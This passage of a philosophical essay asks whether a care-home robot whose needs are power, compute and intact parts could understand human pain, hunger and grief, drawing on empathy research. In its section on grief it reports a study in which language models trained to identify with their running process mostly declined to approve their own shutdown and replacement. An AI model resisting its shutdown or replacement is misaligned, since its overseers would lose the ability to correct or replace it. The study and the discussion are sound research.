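A robot's damage sensor can indicate which part is damaged and how badly. Human pain carries similar information, but it is also unpleasant and makes people want it to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers mostly treated pain as sensory in the twentieth century but have recently paid more attention to its emotional and motivating side.

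People can feel the sensory part of pain without the unpleasant part. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) discusses people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow damage to the insula. They say they are in pain, sometimes intense pain, but it doesn't distress them. One such patient never tried to get away from an examiner who pricked her, pinched her and struck her with hard objects. Some people who had lobotomies for chronic pain said the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. Their reflexes were intact, and often exaggerated. Since a person untroubled by pain could still snatch their arm away from a hot plate, a robot that does the same hasn't shown that it is distressed.

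Gerrans argues that the brain does not neatly separate the damage signal in pain from its badness, though such a separation would be convenient for engineers. Social rejection can activate regions that handle bodily sensation, although nothing has touched the body. Asymbolia also doesn't fit a simple division, because it follows damage to the back of the insula, while researchers associate distress with the front. Gerrans proposes that the brain represents a self that it has to protect, and that in asymbolia it fails to assign the damage signal to that self, so the patient still senses damage but it doesn't seem to matter to her.

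If Gerrans is right, a robot would need to represent damage as happening to itself, as well as measure how bad it is. It isn't obvious what should count as "itself" in a machine whose arm a technician can swap. *Pain asymbolia is not pain* (2023) rejects the usual description of the condition as pain that patients don't mind. If these patients have no pain at all, then sensing damage without minding it is not a kind of pain, and a plain damage sensor has even less in common with human pain than it seemed to.

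Hardware integrity fits the homeostatic rule because the set point is zero damage and repair lowers drive. But human pain can continue when there is little or no injury left to repair, as in some chronic back pain. If the resident with the sore shoulder has this kind of pain, a robot that treated it as a damage reading would wrongly predict that it would stop when the tissue healed.

This comparison supports premise 3 better than hunger does, at least for robots that have only damage sensors. A damage sensor supplies the sensory part of pain, which seemed less involved in empathy in Singer and colleagues' brain scans.

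### Grief and beings that can be restored

A machine can meet its needs for power, compute and hardware with substitutes, such as any compatible charger, an equivalent processor or an identical spare part. Hunger is fairly flexible too, since a man who wanted soup can eat a sandwich. But the widow cannot replace her husband with another man of the same age who is equally good company.

An engineer might try to model her loss by giving the robot a variable for time spent with other people. This robot could be lonely, in the structural sense, but a new companion would bring it back to its set point. A closer model of grief would record time spent with one particular person, whose death would put the set point permanently out of reach. But under the homeostatic rule, reward depends on *changes* in drive, so the robot would be penalized while its drive rose and not once it held steady at a high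 level. The formula for competing needs would match grief a little better, because a permanent deficit would make everything else less rewarding, and bereaved people often lose interest in things they used to enjoy. But this effect would never wear off unless somebody changed the set point, whereas for most people grief eases.

Grief takes time partly because the dead person was part of how the griever lived. Cholbi's *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness* holds that grief is about losing the relationship as it was before the death, and that the griever's sense of who she is had depended on the other person's existence. The writer Joan Didion recalled that she couldn't give away her dead husband's shoes, because he would need them if he came back. She knew he was dead, but in many ways she still thought as if he weren't. The care-home widow may likewise go on choosing television programmes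 to suit both herself and her husband.

The philosopher Dan Moller imagines super-resilient beings who understand that someone has died but feel no grief. A human being who had shared a life with that person probably could not be like this, because understanding the loss includes slowly finding out how much has changed. A robot might understand it without grief, because once somebody changed one entry in its database, it would revise every plan that involved the dead person within hours.

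Killikelly, Stelzer and Amiel Castro (2026), in *Grief as a neuroendocrine transition*, describe research on how losing someone close affects us biologically as well as psychologically. *My Tears Have Been My Food, Both Day and Night* draws on attachment theory, according to which the people closest to us help regulate our biological systems, so losing them can upset those systems. The widow may therefore have bodily needs that her husband's company used to meet. But her grief is not itself a deficit in her body, even if it causes some, because if a doctor gave her something that restored her sleep and appetite, her husband would still be dead and she would still have reason to grieve.

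Machines complicate the idea of an irreplaceable individual. Suppose two robots have worked together in the care home for years, and one falls downstairs and is wrecked. The staff load the previous night's backup into a new body. In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) count two systems as the same "functional self" when their present memories, beliefs and goals are similar and play similar roles, whatever their history. By this standard the surviving robot has its colleague back, apart from a day's memories. Yoshizawa and Kanai do not claim to settle whether the restored robot is literally the same individual, which might be what a griever cares about.

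Results in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) make it less plausible that a being that can be copied must regard copies as good enough. Hao and Ho trained five language models on short dialogues that stated what the word "I" referred to, without expressing any preferences. They then asked the models whether to approve shutting down their current deployment and handing its work to an identical one. Without this training, the models approved in 47% of responses. Versions trained to identify with their weights (the numbers that training produces), their model family, their goals or their preferences approved in 74% to 95%, while versions trained to identify with the particular running process approved in 11%. The models were choosing in imagined scenarios about their own replacement, so the results don't show how a model would respond to losing somebody else.

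The robot might also become attached to someone who has no backup, such as the widow's husband. His death would then be as final for the robot as it is for her. But the robot has no such attachment, and its needs for power, compute and intact parts don't give it one. Grief is therefore the strongest of the three cases for premise 3, though it depends on how people build robots now and doesn't show that no machine could grieve.

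### Trigger mismatch and missing states

A robot that uses itself as a model of people can misread them even if some of its states are close enough to theirs. In a *trigger mismatch*, the robot and the person can have the same state, but different things cause it in each. With a *missing state*, the person has a kind of state that the robot has never had or cannot have.

Suppose low battery is close enough to hunger to count as the same state. The power fails at the care home just after lunch. The robot can't charge, so it expects the residents to be getting hungry too, although they have just eaten. It overlooks the man who sent his lunch back untouched, because an untouched tray has never drained the robot's battery. This is a trigger mismatch, and information can correct it. Once the robot knows that meals do for him what charging does for it, it can treat a day without food as it would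 treat a day without charging.

The robot has no state like the widow's grief, so telling it that bereavement causes grief doesn't fix its simulation. A human visitor who has never lost anyone close has a milder version of the problem, since she presumably could grieve. People born unable to feel pain are a closer parallel to the robot.

The robot's problem depends on how similar its states must be to ours. If they only need to share a good-or-bad dimension, the robot already has bad states and just hasn't learned that a death can trigger them. A rule that a husband's death is very bad would fix this. The robot would then know that the widow was in a bad way, but not that she might want to keep his shoes, or that a cheerful new companion might be the last thing she wanted. A critic of premise 3 can make human and machine states look alike by describing them coarsely, and a defender can make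 them look different by describing them in detail. The reasonable way to choose a level of detail is to ask what the robot has to get right.

A machine can differ from us in how it expresses its internal states as well as in what causes them. Yoshida and Man's agents can read each other because they show a given internal state in the same way. But a robot that shows low charge with a red light can't learn what a grimace means by studying itself.

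### Function and feeling

Lim and Yalçin ask what separates a robot that has a low battery from one that feels bad about it. Robotic vacuum cleaners already return to their docks when their charge is low, and few people think they feel anything. Giving one a set point and a curved drive function would make it behave more like a hungry animal, but would not obviously answer the question.

Yoshizawa and Kanai cite the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access conscious, roughly, if it is available for reasoning and action. They argue that researchers can study how a system organizes its memories and goals without first deciding whether it is phenomenally conscious. Researchers can study needs the same way. An experimenter can find out whether a robot's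 want fades as its battery charges, or whether anything in the robot changes when a resident dies, without knowing whether the robot feels anything.

A defender of premise 3 can therefore argue from function alone. A robot that modeled hunger on its own want for compute would expect the man to go on eating, and one in which nothing responds to a death would get no result when it simulated the widow. These failures would remain even if the robot felt its own states vividly, so the defender doesn't have to deny that machines can feel. This is an advantage, because nobody yet knows how to settle whether they do.

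A defender could instead say that a machine's states are like ours in the way that matters only if the machine feels them. This would matter for affect sharing, since a robot that feels nothing cannot feel what the hungry man feels. But its lack of feeling would give no reason to expect it to misjudge when or how much he wants to eat. The requirement would also make premise 3 as uncertain as machine consciousness, because even a robot whose states worked exactly as human hunger does might not feel them.

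## People who cannot feel what they see others feel

According to premise 2 of the shared-needs argument, a model can produce only states its owner can have, so the robot in the care home cannot simulate grief. The few people with congenital insensitivity to pain are in something like the robot's position. Their pain fibres have been abnormal from birth, so a burn or a broken bone has never hurt them. If they can understand other people's pain only by using themselves as the model, they should be bad at it.

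*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains the reasoning behind such tests. If a task depends on simulating an experience, people who have never had the experience should do worse at it. If they do as well as everyone else, the task doesn't require the simulation. Equal performance is the more informative result, because people with a rare disorder probably differ from others in several ways, any of which could make them do worse.

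Even equal performance would not refute premise 2, though. A patient who correctly judges that a burn hurts may have worked it out without simulating anything. That would count against premise 4, which says that no other route gives a good enough understanding. Or she may have simulated the burn with another bad state of her own, such as fear. Her model would still have returned a state she can have, but the result would count against premise 3, because a fairly distant state would have been close enough.

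### Described injuries, pained faces and filmed accidents

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared twelve patients with congenital insensitivity to pain to a control group. The paper, as quoted in the blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), reports that prolonged pinpricks, hard pressure, pinching and temperatures of 0 and 50 °C caused the patients no discomfort and did not make them grimace or pull away.

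In one task, the patients rated from 1 to 10 how painful various situations would be for someone else, including a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. In another, they judged pain from people's facial expressions. Their results on both tasks were similar to the controls'. The third task used film clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back and a woman falling forward on a treadmill, with no visible or audible reaction to the injury. The patients' pain ratings were significantly lower than the controls' and more variable, and the clips upset them less.

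The first two results would be expected if people can learn about pain from others. Anyone who grows up among people who feel pain normally hears that dentists' drills hurt and sees how people's faces look when they are in pain. The clips included no familiar description and showed no face, so the patients had to judge the pain from the event itself. Controls could presumably imagine the fall happening to them, and the patients' low ratings suggest that imagining this helps people judge the pain.

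The patients may also have lacked information. A person who has fallen off a skateboard remembers how much it hurt, and she can use this memory as a fact about skateboards without simulating anything. A patient has no such memories and may never have heard anyone discuss treadmills. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that the controls were right, only that the patients' answers differed from what most people would say, because nobody knows how much the skateboarder's back hurt.

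The patients and controls had similar scores on a questionnaire about how readily they feel other people's emotions. Patients with higher scores gave higher pain ratings, both for faces and for accidents, while the controls showed no such relationship. Danziger and his co-authors conclude that a person who cannot feel pain may greatly underestimate it in others, especially without emotional cues, unless she has enough empathy to make up for this.

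If that is right, it complicates premise 5, that caring depends on understanding or shared feeling. Some patients may have recognized how bad an injury was partly because they were already inclined to be moved by other people. But a correlation among only twelve patients can easily mislead. The same people might also have scored high on both measures for an unrelated reason, such as wanting to seem considerate.

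The study suggests that the care-home robot is most likely to have trouble when the man with the hurt shoulder shows no sign of pain. It could learn what to do when he winces or says that it hurts. But if he had fallen in an empty corridor and then sat quietly in his chair, a robot that had only seen the fall on camera might not take it seriously enough.

### Activity in pain regions without pain

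Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron then scanned people with the condition. In *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), they expected the patients to show less activity than usual in the anterior insula and the nearby mid-cingulate cortex, regions that respond both to one's own pain and to other people's. They also expected that trying to imagine an unfamiliar pain might engage regions along the brain's midline that people use to take another's emotional perspective. *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) quotes both predictions.

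*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 controls watched videos of injuries and of pained faces. The insula and mid-cingulate cortex responded in both groups. The researchers concluded that activity in these regions need not come from the observer's own pain circuits. It might instead be a response to seeing that something emotionally bad is happening.

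In the controls, though, more activity in these regions went with more bodily arousal, while in the patients it did not. Jarrett takes this to suggest that the controls were simulating the pain in a more bodily way. The second prediction had more support. Among the patients, higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, as Newton (2013) also reports in *Walking a fine line*. A press release from Cell Press (2009) describes this as imagination and perspective taking standing in for personal experience. The correlation fits that description, but it can't show that midline activity enabled the patients to understand others' pain.

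Tim Salomons and colleagues applied stimuli that would hurt most people to people with congenital insensitivity to pain. The supposed pain regions of the brain responded, although the participants felt no pain. NOI Group's *Hard to ignore* quotes the researchers as calling it "logically flawed" to read such activity as a sign of pain.

Both studies weaken some of the evidence for premise 1, that empathy works by using oneself as the model. The patients' insulas respond to other people's injuries even though the patients have no pain of their own to reuse. So when Singer and colleagues found that a woman's insula responded both to her own shocks and to her partner's, she may not have been reusing her own pain. The two responses might overlap only in registering that something bad or important is happening. If so, a robot wouldn't need anything much like human pain to have the overlapping part,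 but it would need a general bad state that human injuries could set off.

### People born without the limb

Someone can also lack the body part that she sees injured. In *Understanding otherness* (2012), Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues studied one woman born without arms or legs. According to a review that Gerrans quotes, when people born without a body part see that part in pain, this activates "only" regions for emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula. They understand the pain, according to the review, by inference rather than through an emotional echo of it. This agrees with the findings on Danziger's patients, but a woman born without hands can usually feel pain in the rest of her body. She has probably hurt some other part of herself, and could imagine that pain somewhere else.

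Research on recognizing *actions* has used larger groups. An influential theory holds that we understand other people's actions by mirroring them, which means activating the motor plans we would use for the same movement. A person born without arms has no such plans for arm movements. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, compared eight people born without normal upper limbs with 27 controls. When an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors, the two groups recognized them equally efficiently. When animations reduced a moving body to a few dots at the joints, the eight were significantly less accurate for arm actions than for leg actions.

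Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that simulation is a backup, like lip-reading, which helps most when speech is hard to hear. People normally recognize an action by matching what they see to a stored description of it. When they can't see the action well enough for a quick match, silently imitating the movement keeps it in mind longer, which gives them more time to identify it.

Patients who had never felt pain showed the same pattern with the accident clips that showed no faces, doing worse only when the usual cues were missing. The parallel is loose, since recognizing that someone is playing the violin involves no feeling for the violinist. But it makes the pain results less likely to be peculiar to one disorder. Vannuscorps and Caramazza also cite tests of people born with facial paralysis, who can't copy a grimace with their own faces. Some of them recognize expressions as well as anyone,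 so they evidently don't need to copy an expression to recognize it.

*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* says that effective empathy apparently requires intact signals from the body. This claim is hard to reconcile with the patients who judged pained faces normally. People with spinal cord injuries may also be in chronic pain, and the paper acknowledges that other mechanisms could explain their unusual responses to others' pain.

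### Patients whom a soft touch hurts

Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2010), in *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, asked ordinary volunteers, who could feel pain themselves, to imagine the feelings of patients, some of whom were hurt by different things than they were. The volunteers looked at photographs of a needle entering someone's hand or a cotton swab touching it. The researchers told them that some of the hands belonged to people with a rare neurological disease, who felt pain from the swab and only a touch from the needle. The other hands supposedly belonged to people with tinnitus, who reacted to both objects normally.

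The volunteers tried to imagine vividly what each patient felt. After half the photographs, they either rated the patient's pain from 0 to 100 or saw the patient's face, pained or neutral, and decided whether it matched the patient's feelings. The analysis covered 23 people. They made the following mistakes in matching faces.

| Patient | Needle | Cotton swab |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts as the volunteers would | 3% wrong | 0.6% wrong |
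| Has the reversed reactions | 8.7% wrong | 2.7% wrong |

Participants were right more than nine times out of ten even in the hardest case, where a needle entered the hand of someone it would not hurt. They took about 2.1 seconds to judge the face in that case, compared with 1.6 seconds when the needle hurt. Their pain ratings mostly followed what the patients supposedly felt, but they rated painless needles as slightly more painful than painless swabs, so their own dislike of needles still had some effect on their ratings.

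This experiment tests trigger mismatch, not a missing state. Every volunteer knew what pain was like and only had to learn that a cotton swab caused it in these patients. The results support the view that information can correct a mismatch, though not perfectly. They also suggest that correction is harder in one direction, since volunteers had little trouble imagining pain from an object that would not have hurt them but found it harder to imagine no pain from one that would. If a robot were similar, it would learn fairly easily that a missed lunch is bad for a man, but it might have more trouble unlearning the prediction that residents will be hungry during a power cut.

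After the scan, the volunteers reported how they had felt while imagining the patients. They felt more empathic concern for patients in pain, whether a needle or a swab had caused it. When the patient felt no pain, the needle caused no more concern than the swab, but it did cause more personal distress. So the volunteers' concern depended on what the patient felt, while their distress depended partly on what they would have felt themselves. This is some evidence that people can care about someone who reacts differently from them, provided they know how that person reacts. However, the volunteers were only reporting mild feelings about photographs, and the study didn't test whether they would help anyone.

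Imagining pain from the swab activated the insula and cingulate cortex, much as imagining pain from the needle did. But part of the brain that registers touch on the hand responded more when an ordinary patient received the needle. Lamm and colleagues think this is because observers share more of the bodily detail of a pain when they would react the same way. A simpler possibility is that, because the comparison was between photographs of needles and photographs of swabs, the sight of a needle going into skin might by itself produce a stronger response in regions for touch. The researchers also used a lenient statistical threshold for comparing conditions, which they acknowledge does not control the rate of false positives.

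When the needle was painless, a region on the right side of the frontal lobe that helps suppress unwanted responses was more active. The increase was larger in volunteers who described themselves as good at taking others' perspectives. They may have been keeping their own reactions out of the simulation, as Goldman's procedure requires. To check that volunteers were not simply looking away from the needle, the researchers tracked the eye movements of a separate group, who looked at painless needles for about as long as at painless swabs.

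In another part of the experiment, the volunteers saw the same kinds of photograph for 0.8 seconds and only had to spot odd details, such as a needle with its tip missing. The pain regions didn't respond. This counts against the view that merely seeing an injury triggers a pain-like response in the observer. Preston and de Waal can reply that their perception-action account concerns observers who attend to the other's state, whereas these volunteers were attending to odd details in the photographs.

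### Lowering the observer's own pain

Rütgen and colleagues gave observers a sham painkiller, which reduced both their own pain and their empathy for another person's pain. *Imaging empathy and prosocial emotions* (Lamm, Rütgen and Wagner, 2019) reports that the sham drug also reduced activity in the brain networks shared by pain and empathy for pain. Other researchers have found a similar drop in self-reported empathy after people took acetaminophen, an ordinary painkiller.

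Conversely, seeing another person in pain seems to affect how people feel their own pain. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* describes an experiment in which people watched an actor receive painful heat while they felt heat themselves. Watching him made their own pain more intense and more unpleasant, and the effect was stronger in people who had a positive attitude toward him.

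Lamm, Rütgen and Wagner acknowledge that a placebo might dull unpleasant feelings in general, in which case observer and sufferer would share something unpleasant but not pain in particular. They also say that researchers need to show whether the findings extend to other emotions. This matters for the shared-needs argument because the widow's grief was the strongest case for premise 3.

The finding that a temporary loss of pain reduces empathy is compatible with the finding that people who have never felt pain judge it well in others. People who feel pain may use their own to judge other people's, but it doesn't follow that this is the only way to do it. Danziger's patients had their whole lives to find other ways to recognize pain, while the placebo volunteers had no time to find any and may not have noticed that their judgment had changed.

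A robot would be more like the patients than the volunteers if it had the chance to learn. The placebo result is more worrying for a robot that already relies on its own damage sensors to judge human pain. If an engineer turned those sensors down to let the robot lift heavier loads, it might also start to underrate the pain of the man with the hurt shoulder.

### Familiarity in place of experience

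Physiotherapists who treat stroke patients spend years handling limbs that don't move properly, but most have never had a stroke. *Effects of pseudoexperience on the understanding of hemiplegic movements in physical therapists* (Watanabe, Katsuyama and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this experience helps them know what the patients feel. The participants were 19 physiotherapists, with an average of almost nine years' experience of such patients, and 19 people with little or none. All watched videos of six people with hemiplegia, a paralysis of one side of the body, opening and closing their hands.

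The researchers first asked the six people what the movement had felt like. From their answers, they chose 11 descriptions that fully matched what all six had felt, such as that the hand was heavy or stiff, or that it was irritating to move. The viewers then rated how far each description applied. Since all 11 applied fully, stronger agreement counted as greater accuracy.

The physiotherapists were more accurate on all 11 items. They rated the patients' *healthy* hands more negatively than the other viewers did on only one item, grip strength, so their accuracy doesn't seem to come from simply agreeing with every negative description. They also scored no higher on a standard empathy questionnaire, so a caring temperament doesn't seem to explain their advantage either.

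Watanabe and colleagues say the physiotherapists have "pseudoexperience" and think that years of touching and watching patients have changed how the physiotherapists' brains represent the body. Their brains responded more strongly than the others' to the paralysed hands, in regions for understanding actions and in one for understanding minds. But the physiotherapists may also have recognized the signs of a stroke and remembered what patients had told them. The study can't separate these explanations, or show whether touching patients matters more than watching them. It included no viewers with hemiplegia, so it can't show how close familiarity with the condition comes to having it.

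Among the viewers without experience, those who rated themselves as better at taking other people's perspectives were more accurate on four of the items (correlations of 0.63 to 0.82). The physiotherapists showed no such relationship. Similarly, empathy scores predicted the ratings of people who can't feel pain, but not those of the controls. In both studies, disposition seemed to matter most for observers who had neither experience nor familiarity to rely on. The groups were small, and the questionnaires measured somewhat different things, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

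Watanabe and Kuruma (2025), in *Understanding Empathy Toward Dissimilar Others in Challenging Everyday Interactions*, looked more closely at what unfamiliar viewers get right. They showed videos to 33 people who had never worked or lived with anyone with a physical disability. In the videos, eight people who had had strokes grasped a plastic bottle or another person's hand, sometimes with the paralysed hand and sometimes with the other. None of the viewers realized that any of the hands were paralysed, but they correctly judged that the movements of the paralysed hands felt more awkward and irritating.

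The viewers were less reliable about the good feelings. The eight performers had all felt relief when the paralysed hand grasped a person's hand. With the bottle, their main good feeling was of a firm grip. The viewers rated relief higher when the paralysed hand held a person's hand than when it held the bottle, but they did the same for the healthy hand, so they may just have assumed that holding someone's hand is reassuring. They rated firmness lower for the bottle. Presumably they inferred from the clumsy grip that it felt weak, when it felt firm to a person who often can't hold a bottle at all.

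A physiotherapist might have avoided this mistake, although the 2025 study didn't test any. Looking harder at the hand won't correct it, because the feeling depends on what the person is used to. Somebody who had asked a few patients would probably have got it right, whether or not she could feel what they felt, and a robot could ask them too.

Familiarity can also reduce shared feeling while improving understanding. Lamm, Rütgen and Wagner cite research on experienced acupuncturists, whose brains do not show the activity that researchers associate with affect sharing when they are confronted with other people's pain. The acupuncturists appear to regulate their reactions instead. Nobody had yet tested whether they also feel less concern for their patients. If they don't, that would be good evidence that a carer can feel concern without sharing the patient's feelings.

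### The suffering that these people do have

All of these studies are limited as tests of premise 2 because every observer could still suffer in some ways. People with congenital insensitivity to pain can be lonely, frightened or bereaved. Jarrett suggests that Danziger's patients may have drawn on such experiences, since grief and social exclusion also engage the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex. If they did, they were still simulating, using a related state in place of the physical pain they could not feel.

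Their disorder also affects the peripheral nerves, as *Misery and Empathy* points out, which carry pain signals from the body, and not the parts of the brain that make pain unpleasant. Premise 2 concerns states that the model's owner *can* have. A patient who can be miserable may have most of what it takes to find an injury horrible, even though no injury of her own has ever felt horrible to her. The robot doesn't have these nerves, and nothing in it could be miserable.

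The other observers had even more experience to draw on. Lamm's volunteers had felt pain themselves, and a physiotherapist who has woken up with a numb arm has some idea of what it is like when a hand won't move as intended. All these people also grew up among other humans, and many must have heard an adult say how much something hurt when they were children.

The studies therefore give good reason to reject a strong version of the shared-needs argument, in which an observer must have had the exact state she is trying to understand. They provide much less evidence about an observer that has never had a bad state of any kind. Studies of human volunteers can't settle that question, because a person who couldn't suffer at all would have to lack far more than the ability to feel pain.

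## Errors people make when they use themselves as the model

Most people have the same needs as the person they are trying to understand, and they still make mistakes about him. This is consistent with premise 2, that a model can return only states its owner can have, because an owner who can have the right state may still come up with the wrong one. The mistakes matter to anyone who hopes to make a robot understand hunger by giving it something like hunger. They also show how well humans do, which is a fair standard for a robot in a care home.

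### Predicting oneself, then adjusting

*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) proposes that people predict someone else's reaction to an emotional situation in two steps. They first predict their own reaction, then adjust for how they think the other person differs from them. "Emotional" here covers hunger, thirst, pain and craving, as well as fear and embarrassment. For example, a care worker estimating the hunger of an old man who hasn't eaten since yesterday would first imagine going without food herself. She might then lower her estimate because she thinks old people have smaller appetites.

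Earlier research had focused on mistakes in the adjustment, since people tend to overestimate how much others resemble them. Van Boven and his co-authors argue that much of the error arises in the first step, because people are bad at predicting *themselves* in a state they are not currently in. They call this an empathy gap. Someone in a "cold" state, such as being full, underestimates how much a "hot" state, such as hunger, would change what she wants and does. Conversely, a hungry person overestimates how much chocolate cake would tempt her after a large meal. Emotions change what people notice and how they interpret it, and people have little insight into these changes. A care worker who has just had lunch could therefore know exactly how the man differs from her and still underestimate his hunger, because she underestimates what her own would be.

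In one study, students read about three hikers who had to go without food for several days. When the students described how they had imagined the hikers' thoughts and feelings, 79% mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. The researchers had asked them to imagine the ordeal, though, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people do this unprompted.

In a second study, people at a campus gym read about three hikers lost in Colorado without food or water. They were randomly assigned to answer questions either just before exercising or just after, when they were hot and thirsty.

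| Judgment | Before exercise | After exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst would be worse than hunger for the hikers | 57% | 88% |
| Thirst would be worse than hunger for me | 61% | 92% |
| The hikers would regret having no water more than having no food | 52% | 82% |
| I would regret having no water more than having no food | 61% | 88% |

The two groups can't both have been right about the hikers. Thirst seems to have affected how people judged the hikers only by changing how they judged themselves. Once the researchers accounted for people's judgments of themselves, neither exercise nor thirst explained anything more about their judgments of the hikers. This fits the two-step model, although correlations can't fully establish which judgment people made first.

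People can also misjudge others who are in exactly their own position. In another experiment, participants were offered $5 to dance to "Super Freak" in front of a large audience, and 8% agreed. Among people who only imagined the offer, 31% thought they would accept, which is an empathy gap. But the people who really faced the choice also guessed that 31% of the others would accept, almost four times the actual share, even though they had felt the fear themselves. They apparently erred in the second step, because people tend to believe that embarrassment affects others less than it affects them.

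A very small difference can mislead two people about each other. Researchers gave coffee mugs to some participants at random, so owners and buyers differed only in whether they had just been handed a mug. Owners wanted at least $5.78 on average to sell, and buyers would pay at most $1.69. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.30, while buyers guessed that owners would want $4.18, so each side erred toward its own price.

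Too much experience can also cause an empathy gap. People who had copied out a joke five times found it less funny than people who had copied it once, and they also expected it to be less funny to someone hearing it for the first time. A nurse who has sat with many widows may similarly underestimate a new widow's grief.

### Guesses with a right answer

The hikers were fictional, so nobody could check guesses about what they felt. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) report an experiment with 1,566 participants in which guesses could be checked. "Workers" counted symbols in a grid, at about 75 seconds a round, and then stated how many more rounds they would do for a bonus. Those who had done five rounds were fairly fresh and were willing to do about 10.6 more per dollar, while those who had done twenty were tired and were willing to do about 6.8. A separate group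 of "predictors" did the same task and earned 50 cents for each guess within five rounds of the workers' average.

On average, predictors were accurate about workers in the same state as themselves. But fresh predictors overestimated how much tired workers would do by about 50%, and tired predictors underestimated how much fresh workers would do by about 21%. Roughly half of the fresh predictors' error came from not yet knowing how tedious the task would become. Inexperience doesn't explain the tired predictors' error, because they had been fresh themselves about twenty minutes earlier. Some had guessed correctly at that point, then lowered their guess by about 19% once they were tired.

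Using oneself as the model can be reasonable if one knows nothing else about other people, because a sample of one is better than none. But a tired predictor who reasoned this way should have used her earlier attitude to the task, not her present one. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch conclude that people project their current state even when they have better information.

Everyone in this experiment shared the need for rest, but being tired at the time helped. A robot that worked the same way would understand a hungry man best when its own battery was low, which is also when it would be least able to help him.

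*Food-Induced Emotional Resonance Improves Emotion Recognition* also found a benefit from being in the same state. Participants were better at recognizing happy faces after eating chocolate and quicker to detect disgusted ones after eating fish sauce. However, they would also do better on matching faces if they tended to see their own state in everyone.

People's current state also affects how they explain what someone has already done. According to *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, tired people attribute another person's past behaviour mainly to states such as tiredness, while rested people look for other reasons. A care worker who has eaten and slept well may therefore decide that the hungry man is simply rude.

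People who have shared an experience can even err in the opposite direction from the one empathy gaps would predict. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* describes research in which people decided, before or after lunch, how much money to share with someone else. Those who had eaten gave €2.67 on average, and the hungry ones gave €2.60. Another 197 people were told the first figure and guessed the second. They guessed €1.96 on average, greatly overestimating hunger's effect on generosity. Most of them also believed that they were more selfish when hungry themselves. They may have been relying on a popular theory about hungry people, or on a mistaken idea of their own behaviour. Either way, their own repeated experience of hunger hadn't corrected the error.

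Information about other people might reduce these errors. In a 2000 experiment by the economists Engelmann and Strobel, discussed by Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, participants stopped assuming that others would choose as they did once they received information about others' choices. Engelmann and Strobel later suggested that this happened because the information was free and unusually strong, and in other research the bias persisted despite such information. A robot might do better than people if its designers made it weigh records of what residents had wanted more heavily than its own state.

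### Cancer, childbirth and serious flu

A robot would often have to work from a state that only distantly resembles the one it is trying to understand. To test whether people will do this, Van Boven and colleagues asked 139 students to think for at least two minutes about either Tom, a business executive who had recovered from testicular cancer after aggressive chemotherapy, or Sheila, whose son had nearly died during a long and difficult birth. The students then rated how much they had mentally changed places with Tom or Sheila, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (a great deal).

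| Students | Tom (testicular cancer) | Sheila (difficult birth) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.27 | +2.17 |
| Men | +1.73 | +0.98 |

The students imagined themselves in the other person's place less when they could never have the experience themselves. But even the men who read about Sheila gave ratings well above the bottom of the scale, so they seem to have tried, like Smith's man who sympathizes with a woman in labour.

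None of the male students had had cancer and none of the female students had given birth, yet 52% of the students listed a similar experience of their own. Their examples included serious flu, a boyfriend's cheating and anger at a professor over an unfair grade. Students of the same sex as Tom or Sheila were no more likely to list one (46%) than students of the other sex (57%). Students who listed one reported putting themselves in Tom's or Sheila's place more than those who didn't.

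So people don't need a close counterpart to begin a simulation, and a robot might begin one from a low battery. The study didn't measure how well the students understood Tom or Sheila, so we can't tell from it whether the robot's simulation would lead to understanding. Someone who remembers having flu might get a fair idea of the weakness and nausea that chemotherapy causes. An unfair grade has little in common with a dying baby except that both are bad. A person also needs to know something about cancer to see that flu is the better comparison.

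Feeling that you have been through the same thing as someone else is a poor guide to how accurately you understand them, even when the feeling is justified. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study by Hodges and others that compared new mothers with pregnant women who had never given birth. The new mothers felt more concern for other women who had just given birth and thought they understood them better, but they were no better at working out what such women were thinking during an interview. A robot could make the same mistake if it treated a strong match with one of its own states as a sign that it had understood somebody.

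### Cold, thirst and politics

*Polar Opposites* (The Jury Expert, 2012) describes experiments by the psychologists Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth that tested whether people project their own state onto someone they disagree with. In the first, 120 students in Michigan read about a hiker lost in winter without food, water or extra clothes. Half read the story in a library and half at a bus stop, where the temperature averaged about −14 °C. The hiker was either a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights or a right-wing Republican who opposed them. In the second experiment, 141 students ate salty snacks, with or without water, before reading the story. The figures are the percentages of students who said the most unpleasant thing for the hiker would be cold, in the first experiment, or thirst, in the second.

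| Student's own state | Hiker has similar politics | Hiker has opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors in the cold | 94% | 55% |
| Indoors | 57% | 63% |
| Thirsty | 71% | 37% |
| Not thirsty | 20% | 26% |

Democrats and Republicans get equally cold, and there is no obvious stereotype that they don't. But students who disagreed with the hiker's politics seem to have largely ignored their own cold or thirst when judging the hiker's.

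In a smaller follow-up, hungry students wanted their own university to spend more of its budget on food than students who had eaten did (19% against 11%), but they didn't want more for a rival university. Loyalty could explain this even if they imagined the rival students' hunger as well as that of students at their own university.

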